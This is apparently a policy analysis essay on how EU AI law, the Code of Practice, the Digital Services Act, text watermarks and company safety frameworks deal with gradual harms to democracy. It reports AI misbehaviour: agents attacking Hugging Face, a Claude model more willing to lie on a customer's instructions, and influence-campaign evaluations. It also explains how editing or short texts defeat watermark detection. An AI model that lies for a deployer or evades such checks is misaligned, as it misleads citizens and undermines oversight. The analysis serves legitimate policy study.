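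The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm can come from thousands of separate events. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, gives negative effects on democratic processes as an example of such a risk.

Developers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish noncompliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

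### How the Code of Practice turns the definition into duties

The Act contains little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. That detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other means that it complies.

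A company that signs writes a safety framework and then follows the same steps for each model. It identifies the systemic risks and describes scenarios in which each could happen. It analyses them by studying past incidents, testing the model, working out how the harm might unfold, and estimating how likely and severe it would be. It then compares the results with limits it set in advance. If a risk is over the limit, the company adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It must finish all this before it releases the model, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

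Four risks are always on the company's list:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

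The company has to identify any other systemic risks itself. It lists risks that its model could pose, drawing on examples in an appendix, and keeps those that meet the legal definition. The examples include major accidents, discrimination, the concentration of power, and risks to public mental health and democratic processes. The company therefore has to consider whether its model threatens democratic processes, but if it decides that the threat isn't systemic, it doesn't have to do anything more about it.

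Even the EU's compulsory list of risks is broader than California's. It covers a model that helps a criminal gang carry out a huge cyberattack, whether or not the gang supervises every step. It also covers at least some attacks on elections, because a developer assessing manipulation would have to consider a campaign that uses cloned voices to tell voters the wrong polling day.

But "strategic" suggests that somebody is trying to mislead people. Nobody plans it when a thousand councillors get the same few ideas about housing from the same model. The 20,000 letters to an air quality board come closer, because they aim to persuade people who have an important decision to make. But if every sender is real and every claim is true, it's hard to say whose beliefs anyone has distorted.

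### Why gradual harms struggle to qualify

Gradual harms have the most difficulty meeting the condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A model from several years ago can write a polite letter about water heaters, and cheap software can clone a voice. If ordinary models can do the damage, a developer can reasonably argue that the danger isn't specific to the most advanced ones.

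The abilities that meet this condition also change as technology improves. In the UK persuasion experiments, extra training made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An ability that only leading models had in one year may be available to everyone two years later, which would weaken the legal case for treating it as a systemic risk just as more people became able to misuse it. Manipulation would remain covered because it is on the compulsory list, but damage to public comment processes is not on that list.

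The Code of Practice also lists features that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic. Slow damage to an institution often has several of them: it grows with the number of users, sets off other problems, and is hard to reverse. But a risk that isn't linked to high-impact capabilities doesn't qualify, however many of these features it has.

The Code creates a similar difficulty by letting a developer skip some of the work, such as hiring outside evaluators, when a new model is "similarly safe" to an older one. A model qualifies if it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, brings no materially different risk scenarios and has no other known feature that adds risk. That makes sense for weapons risks, where the danger depends mostly on what the model can do. The burden of messages on an agency, however, depends more on the model's price and popularity, so a model that is no more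 capable than its predecessor but costs a tenth as much could do more harm.

There is still a good reason for the condition. Without it, the developer of a frontier model would be responsible for anything any chatbot could do, while the developers of smaller models that did the same things would not. Harms that depend on how people use AI also seem to belong in rules about its use.

The condition does not exclude every gradual harm. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can do most people's jobs, and the most advanced models will presumably be the first to reach that level. The concentration of power is therefore more plausibly a systemic risk than the flood of letters, even though nobody can measure it yet.

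The Code also asks developers identifying risks to consider how fast people are adopting their models, which could help them spot gradual harms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, met the Code's signatories in July 2026 and explained how developers could study a model's use as part of monitoring it after release. A developer that did this might notice a surge of letters to public agencies, which no test before release could reveal.

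### The fight over the Code's list

The Code's first draft, in November 2024, covered gradual harms more fully. Its list of risks included large-scale discrimination, and its entry on persuasion and manipulation mentioned election interference, declining trust in the media and the homogenisation of knowledge.

The third draft, in March 2025, split the list of risks in two. Developers would always have to assess the four risks that remain in the final Code. The second list, for "potential consideration", included risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes.

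Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology. They said legislators had never meant addressing these risks to be optional, and that a voluntary code was the wrong place to narrow a law. Civil society groups made similar complaints. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in protest because it thought the draft did nothing for people's access to reliable information.

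The experts who chaired the drafting groups relied on the wording of the Act. They wanted the compulsory list to contain risks that clearly met the legal definition, including its condition about high-impact capabilities. Under the Act, they also had to take account of international approaches, which by then concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The legislators were right about the Act's purpose, since its recital mentions democratic processes, but the chairs had the stronger argument about the text because a recital can't remove a condition from a definition.

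The final text of July 2025 was a compromise. The compulsory list still had four entries, but developers "will draw upon" the other examples, previously listed only for potential consideration, when they look for further risks. A company that signs therefore can't ignore democratic processes altogether.

In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), the Brussels-based European Partnership for Democracy welcomed the references to democracy but found them too vague to protect elections. It wanted a separate category for civic discourse and elections, naming specific threats, including vote suppression, forged election records and government use of AI without explanation. It also complained that civil society made up only 11 percent of the participants in the drafting, while nearly half came from industry.

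The paper says that democracy-related risks appear only under manipulation and describes the appendix on types of risk as covering broader categories, but that appendix also lists democratic processes among its examples. Its criticism of vagueness is stronger, because two companies could both "draw upon" the same example and reach opposite conclusions. Some of its proposals would be hard for a model's developer to carry out. For example, a developer usually can't tell whether a ministry explains its decisions properly, though the ministry can.

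Meta declined to sign the Code, but it still has a legal duty to assess systemic risks. It avoids only the Code's particular list of risks and method for assessing them. The European Partnership for Democracy's further objection, that companies such as Meta can opt out of the Code without consequence, therefore goes too far.

### Elections, benefits and courts

The Act's rules on uses don't depend on how capable a model is, so they could cover risks that the model rules miss. The strictest ones ban certain practices, including manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The European Partnership for Democracy thinks this ban might cover some ways of targeting voters, but that proving a particular system caused significant harm would be very difficult.

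The next category is high-risk systems, which are legal but heavily regulated. They include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, systems that help judges research and apply the law, and systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep records, and make sure people can supervise it.

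The election category leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. A bigger limit is that it covers only systems "intended" to influence elections or voting, and the Act judges intent by the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general chatbot has no electoral purpose, so it isn't high-risk even if a million people ask it how to vote. A consultant who turns a general model into a tool for persuading voters takes on the provider's duties, but someone who built one to send voters to the polls on the wrong day would be unlikely to comply with them.

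Some organisations must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a high-risk system. They have to describe how and how often they will use it, whom it could affect and harm, who will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This would help in the earlier example of a benefits office that wrongly refused 200,000 people, because managers would have to consider wrongful refusals before using the system. The Act also gives people in that position a right to an explanation of the system's part in the decision.

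However, the duty to assess how an AI system affects people's rights applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. It therefore doesn't normally cover political parties and campaign consultants, who are the most likely to use AI to influence voters.

Each assessment also covers one system in one organisation. If 50 agencies each decide that their own system is acceptable, nobody has to assess the combined effect on a citizen who deals with all 50.

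None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems, and Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the changes for regulated products and for marking AI output.

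| Rule in the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties for new models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same marks, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
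| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for elections, benefits and courts | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

France will elect a president in April 2027, eight months before the election category applies. Enforcement may take longer, because most of it falls to national authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission which office would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

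### Labels that readers can see

The labelling rules are already in force and affect many more people. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has to disclose it. Organisations must also disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on systemic risks, gives practical advice. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, announced the final version in June in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

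The EU AI Act lets a newspaper publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor checks it and takes responsibility for it. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) finds this strange. The rule is easier to defend if its aim is to protect the press as an institution, because readers who find an error can still blame a named publisher. A label would tell them that AI was used, but not who is responsible for the article.

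Private individuals don't have to label text they generate with AI for personal use. A resident can ask a chatbot for a letter to the city council and send it without disclosing that AI wrote it. Any sign that it is AI-written has to be in the text when the chatbot produces it.

### The dispute over watermarks

The Act also requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. Providers can put a signed note in the metadata of images and other files. Because plain text can't carry such a note, they hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the words. Under the labelling code, providers should watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to the law firm Freshfields.

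Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. Normally, a random number determines whether the model describes the weather as "grey" or "overcast". With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice a difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

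This works poorly on short passages. Suppose ordinary text matches the key at 50 percent of these open choices, and watermarked text at 60 percent. In a passage with 20 choices, that means about 10 matches against 12, which is too close to tell apart. With 200 choices, it means about 100 against 120, and ordinary text would reach 120 only a few times in a thousand.

Editing weakens the pattern quickly because each check depends on neighbouring words. If a check involves one word and the four before it, changing a quarter of all words at random leaves about 24 percent of the checks intact (0.75⁵). The watermarked passage with 200 choices would then match the key about 105 times, which looks like chance.

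The argument began in August 2026, when Anthropic said that text from new Claude models would carry a watermark worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press release written by people could carry an AI mark even if Claude had only tidied it up. Stan noted that the Act exempts standard editing such as grammar correction, but Anthropic's watermark does not. Anthropic replied that Claude chooses few of the words in a light edit, so a detector will often find no watermark. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

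Others feared that the watermark would make the writing worse, but this seems the weakest of the complaints. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the labelling code, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the code has a 200-token threshold. Anthropic also cites a Google DeepMind test in which users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally.

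Mike Masnick raises an objection in Techdirt that is harder to answer. He thinks the EU was preparing for a wave of deepfakes that never really came, and that the watermark will mostly serve people who want to accuse others of using AI. The watermark shows only whether AI was involved, not how it helped. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, considers it reasonable at this scale not to separate text that Claude wrote from text that it helped with. That may be reasonable for the technology, but it doesn't help a student whose teacher also treats the two as the same.

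A watermark might still be worth the trouble if it protected public agencies from floods of generated text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports detection rates that give a rough idea of whether OpenAI's version could do so. OpenAI sets its detector to flag no more than 1 percent of unmarked text by mistake. At that setting, it catches about 80 percent of watermarked 200-token passages, but 17 percent after someone changes a quarter of the words.

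The invented agency described earlier receives 8,100 comments a month from a campaign and 900 from people writing independently, 300 of whom had help from AI. In this example, all the AI text comes from OpenAI's models, each comment is 200 tokens long, and the agency sets aside whatever the detector flags.

| Each month (illustrative) | Nobody edits the text | The campaign changes a quarter of the words |
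|---|---|---|
| Campaign comments flagged, out of 8,100 | 6,480 | 1,377 |
| Independent comments written with AI flagged, out of 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Independent comments written without AI flagged, out of 600 | 6 | 6 |
| Comments left for staff to read | 2,274 | 7,377 |

Staff can read only 1,000 comments a month, so even with the detector they would have too many to read in either case. The detector wrongly flags fewer people who write without AI than the strict filter described earlier. But once the campaign runs its text through a paraphrasing program, a comment from a resident who asked a chatbot for help with her English is almost five times as likely to be flagged as one from the campaign. The campaign could also avoid the watermark by keeping its comments under 200 tokens, because the code's watermarking provision doesn't cover text that short.

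In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October, OpenAI calls text watermarks an early technology with "significant limitations". The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) puts the maximum fine for unmarked output at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

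The Digital Services Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but defines it more broadly. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess several kinds of risk every year, including any foreseeable negative effects "on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must also consider media freedom and pluralism, reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit.

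The Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk fit gradual harm better than any other EU rules. They don't require proof that the harm is specific to advanced technology or that anyone intended it. The European Partnership for Democracy wanted the Code of Practice to copy them. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission used them to open a case against TikTok over its handling of election risks.

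Legislators wrote the Digital Services Act before ChatGPT existed, so it was unclear for years whether it covered chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with this designation.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. However, most people know ChatGPT as a chat window, and its answers there don't always involve a search. The Commission has treated parts of one app differently before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

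The Digital Services Act requires a company to assess its service and "related systems". On one reading, these could include ChatGPT's chat function as well as its search. That seems the better reading, because a voter who asks about a candidate may get an answer based on a search one day and on the model's training the next, from the same model in the same window. OpenAI could hardly assess one kind of answer properly while ignoring the other.

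Even on that reading, many AI products have too few users to meet the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. An assistant that 50,000 civil servants use to draft policy would fall far short, and so would a platform that sends letters to air quality boards. The Act works well for services that shape what a large public reads, but it does little to protect an agency from being overwhelmed by a small service.

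### What the public can see

All of these rules give regulators more information than they give anybody else.

| Rules | What the public can see | What only regulators or approved outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks of models | A summary of training data; in many cases, shortened safety frameworks and model reports | Full frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents |
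| High-risk uses, once the rules apply | Entries in an EU database, including summaries of public bodies' impact assessments, with exceptions for areas such as policing | Full assessments, technical documents and system records |
| Labels and marks | Labels on deepfakes and some text; tools that read the marks in files | Detectors for text watermarks |
| Digital Services Act | Edited risk assessments and audit reports; a searchable archive of advertisements | Unedited reports; internal data, which approved researchers can request |

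Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. The AI Office gets the full model report, including how the company identified its risks. So if a developer decides that its model poses no systemic risk to democratic processes, the AI Office can read its reasons, but the public may never learn that the developer considered the question.

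Access to the watermark detectors is similarly narrow. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations can apply to use its detector. A reader who suspects an article can't check it herself. Masnick's worry about accusations is one reason to restrict access. Another is that a campaign could keep revising its text until a public detector no longer found the mark.

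Regulators can also learn of AI incidents late. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The Commission has since opened channels for public complaints and whistleblowers.

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders the most information, although they have to wait for it. The first platforms it covered had to start assessing their risks in August 2023, but the public did not see the results until November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT's effect on elections would appear in spring 2028.

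Instead of relying on those reports, approved researchers can ask a company for internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Other researchers have a right to data that is publicly visible on a service. This right is much more useful on a social network, where most posts are public, than on ChatGPT, where nearly every conversation is private. Companies don't always cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for keeping researchers from public data they were legally entitled to see.

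## What company safety frameworks test for and publish

Legislators in California and the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice took the idea of a safety framework from the AI companies. In a safety framework, a company commits in advance to add safeguards or hold a model back if the model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three companies test whether their models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or threaten human control. Manipulation is the only danger to democracy that has regularly appeared on their lists of risks, and OpenAI removed it from its main list in 2025.

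### From a named danger to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows most clearly how such a policy works. For biological weapons, it goes like this:

1. **Name the danger.** OpenAI describes how a model could cause severe harm, for example by helping terrorists make a known pathogen.
2. **Set thresholds.** A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help that they couldn't have got from the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it helps an expert create a new kind of threat, or can make one without people.
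3. **Test the model.** Staff use a version that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. The questions cover every stage from the idea to the release of the weapon. If the scores look worrying, OpenAI can order slower checks, such as laboratory studies.
4. **Act on the result.** A model at the High level needs strong enough safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. An internal group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

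These thresholds affected OpenAI's model development in 2026. In August, soon after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. New monitoring added about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covered. OpenAI released Astra in September with the Critical rating and extra safeguards.

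A threshold can slow a company down and cost it money, but the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the change barely raises the overall risk.

Anthropic's original policy was stricter as written. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and reports on the risk from all its deployed models. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause even when the policy doesn't require it, which implies that pausing is now largely its own choice. The July version,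 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also has rules for outside review of the risk reports.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, sets "critical capability levels" for each danger. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but its governance section thin. It also criticizes Google DeepMind for still relying on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

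The companies now also write documents for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's law and the EU's Code. Anthropic has a similar compliance framework alongside its policy.

| Company and policy | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy and control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI that speeds up AI research | Removed |
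| OpenAI, compliance framework (May 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Loss of control; most levels still exploratory | Listed, but with no levels |
| Anthropic, both frameworks (as applied in September 2026) | Chemical and biological | Yes | AI research; models acting against their makers' intentions | Has levels |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | AI research; models that hide what they do | One level, introduced as exploratory |

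### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI's December 2023 framework rated the risk from its models on a scale from low to critical, covering persuasion as well as weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. A model scored "medium" on persuasion if its writing was about as persuasive as a typical news article, and "high" if it could sway opinion across a country. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model rated above medium. Its leading models of 2024 scored medium on persuasion.

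In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune reported that experts were split over the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories.

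The new framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. These are easier to explain with the earlier example, in which cloned-voice robocalls kept 20,000 people from voting and changed who became governor.

- **Plausible:** the calls pass, because anyone can see how they would do the damage.
- **Measurable:** they probably pass, since OpenAI could test whether a model will plan and run such a campaign.
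- **Severe:** they fail, because OpenAI counts a harm only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **New:** this is doubtful, since a human impersonator could have recorded the message in 2021.
- **Immediate or beyond repair:** they pass, because the wrong candidate takes office.

The severity test would exclude a stolen presidential election too, unless it led to mass violence or an economic crisis. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst dangers would get enough attention, and that it has other safeguards for smaller ones. That is reasonable for a team with limited staff, but it assumes that severity can be measured entirely by deaths and economic losses.

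The last criterion would exclude most gradual harm even if OpenAI lowered its severity threshold. People don't feel the decline of a public comment process immediately, and an agency can usually do something to repair it. A permanent loss of citizens' influence could qualify as irreparable, but it would still have to meet the severity threshold.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company was concerned about people misusing models to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants.

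Google DeepMind (2026) explained the design of these tests the following March. Researchers record what participants think about a subject, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group has no AI conversation, another talks to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, and the third talks to a model not explicitly instructed to do so. Afterwards, the researchers measure opinions again and check whether people act differently. They also measure how often the model tries manipulative tactics and how well those tactics work. This distinction is useful because a model that often tries and fails needs a different remedy from one that seldom tries but usually succeeds.

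OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 put manipulation back on the company's list of risks because EU rules require it. The category includes election interference and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes". OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may be a better remedy than testing before it. It also says it won't release a model whose risks exceed acceptable levels, but the framework doesn't define an unacceptable level of manipulation, so it has no manipulation test that could delay a model's release.

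Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes a simulated social network with moderators and opponents, where one of the model's tasks is to use fake grassroots accounts to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model that is less likely to refuse, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are versions of Anthropic's newest model with different safeguards. In September 2026, one version scored within the range for "Tier 2" harmful manipulation, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated, meaning that models already score near the top, and because its targets were simulated people.

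The second of these is the better reason, since the eight-week experiment with real voters found that hidden persuasion had very little effect. A model may saturate a test because the test is too easy or because the model is very good at running influence campaigns. When companies have faced similar doubts about weapons, they have chosen caution. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed a weapons threshold, and OpenAI says it has done the same with its models. Under that approach, Anthropic would have treated the new model as Tier 2.

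### Two model reports from September 2026

The contents list of Anthropic's report gives a rough idea of its priorities. The report runs to about 210 pages.

| Subject in Anthropic's report | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 |
| Cyberattacks | 14 |
| Autonomy and AI research | 9 |
| Alignment | 49 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
| Mental health of users | 4 |
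| Political bias | 2 |
| Election integrity | 2 |
| Influence campaigns | 2 |

Anthropic's September report devotes 39 pages to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and 6 to political bias, elections and influence campaigns. It has no separate section on users' dependence on the model or on the model's effects on courts, agencies or the press. Anthropic's June report also devotes about two pages each to political bias and election integrity.

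Page counts can mislead, because a test with many charts takes up more room than an equally good one with few. Some of the alignment results also matter for institutions. The new model was more likely than recent Claude models to follow a customer's instructions to lie, if it judged the lie to be fairly harmless. A chatbot given such instructions by a company or public office could tell thousands of citizens the same small lie.

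The results also have different consequences. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the general version comes with biological safeguards. A poor score on political bias doesn't trigger any particular safeguard.

Companies have numerical tests for political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published a method that gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and checks whether it answers both requests in each pair equally well. OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Such tests can detect whether a model favours a party, but they are much less useful for detecting the narrowing of public ideas, because a model could treat left and right identically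 and still give a thousand councillors the same short list of housing policies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important points about the model's safety. They concern cyberattacks, alignment, monitoring, attempts to get around safeguards, behaviour at work and online, and high-risk conversations. None is about elections, political bias or institutions.

The report does cover dependence, at least for young people. OpenAI tests how the model treats users under 18 on six subjects, including emotional reliance, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on all six. OpenAI built the tests from unusually difficult conversations and warns that the scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use. Readers can use the scores to compare the safety of models, but not to estimate how many teenagers have come to rely on ChatGPT.

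### What companies publish elsewhere

Most company rules about gradual harm are outside the safety frameworks, in documents such as usage policies. OpenAI broadly bans campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similar ban but relaxed it in September 2025, after users complained that it got in the way of policy research and political writing. Anthropic still forbids deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. A consultant who honestly used AI to draft 20,000 letters for willing residents would probably break OpenAI's rule but might not break Anthropic's, and either company would have to detect a violation before it could enforce its policy.

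Companies also describe some of the misuse they find. OpenAI's *Safety* page includes an October 2026 report on "false front" operations, and OpenAI has publicised cases such as the Iranian attempt to place invented stories in small news outlets. Outsiders can learn from these reports what some customers tried to do, but the company chooses which cases to describe.

Studies of real use are more informative about ordinary customers. One example is Anthropic's study, described earlier, of conversations that could distort users' beliefs. In 2025, OpenAI published a study with economists that found more than 70 percent of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. In another study, with the MIT Media Lab, it looked for signs of emotional dependence in millions of conversations and ran a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people.

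The conversations are private, so nobody outside these companies could have done this research alone, outsiders can't check most of it, and each company decides what to study and whether to publish the results. The studies tend to count kinds of conversation. A count of letters to public agencies, or of benefits offices that use a model, would reveal more about institutions.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, deals with gradual harm more directly than the company's safety framework does. In a passage on concentrated power, Anthropic argues that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, and that AI could remove this check by replacing them. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as those people might have done, even if the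 request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge the legitimacy of a bid for power by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to courts, elections and a free press, and whether the people involved act openly. The constitution absolutely forbids a few things, including helping anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that rulers depend on people who can refuse. Refusal works best when a request is obviously illegitimate, such as a plan to ignore an election result. When an insurer replaces its claims staff, or an official asks for help with one paragraph of a surveillance contract, there is usually nothing illegitimate for Claude to refuse.

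To protect people's ability to think for themselves, the constitution says that Claude should not manipulate them and should avoid encouraging dependence they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Relying on experts and encyclopedias is healthy, it says, as long as people's trust follows the source's actual reliability. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason well by their own standards. These aims address the narrowing of ideas and the hardening of beliefs, but Claude pursues them one conversation at a time, so it can give each councillor a thoughtful answer without knowing that a thousand others got the same one. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general models, not every specialised one.

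Few of these documents can affect a release.

| What the company publishes | Can it delay or block a release? |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Yes, if the company finds its safeguards inadequate |
| Manipulation tests | In principle at Google DeepMind and Anthropic; OpenAI has no level that would trigger it |
| Tests of political bias, election answers and emotional reliance | At the company's discretion |
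| Usage policies and reports on influence operations | No, they concern customers' conduct after release |
| Studies of real use | No, though they may influence how the company trains the next model |
| Claude's constitution | Only indirectly, if tests show that training has failed badly |

OpenAI has made one promise that goes further. After withdrawing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, it said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it had only rough measurements or its testers' impressions.

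### How much companies disclose about use and impact

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published that December, is the latest edition of the best-known comparison of AI companies' openness. Its researchers scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, such as where the training data came from, how the company tests for risks and how people use the model. A company gets a point for each item it discloses well enough. Seven companies prepared reports about their own models. The index team wrote the other six, including Anthropic's, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

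The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Without IBM, the average would have been about 35. The team added new items and scored some companies for the first time, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

The use and impact of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Disclosure on these subjects also explains why American companies scored higher on average than the others, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that serve the public, although companies that serve the public probably have more influence on what voters read and believe.

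The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The index measures disclosure, not conduct, so a company could earn points for describing a harmful effect in detail even if it did nothing about it.

The scores are now old. They cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 and predate California's disclosure duties and some of the studies of real use. A newer review by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, is more specific to gradual harm. Its two authors went through more than 150 documents to see how 13 companies report on the impact of their models, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They looked at whether companies had improved at sharing information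 about use, supporting research on social effects, and reporting incidents and broken rules.

### Do gradual harms lack clear thresholds?

Companies argue for leaving gradual harms out of release decisions because nobody knows what threshold to set. A model either helps a novice make a pathogen or it doesn't, but no test score marks the point at which a model becomes bad for democracy. The damage also depends on how millions of people use the model, so a company can learn more by monitoring use than by testing before release.

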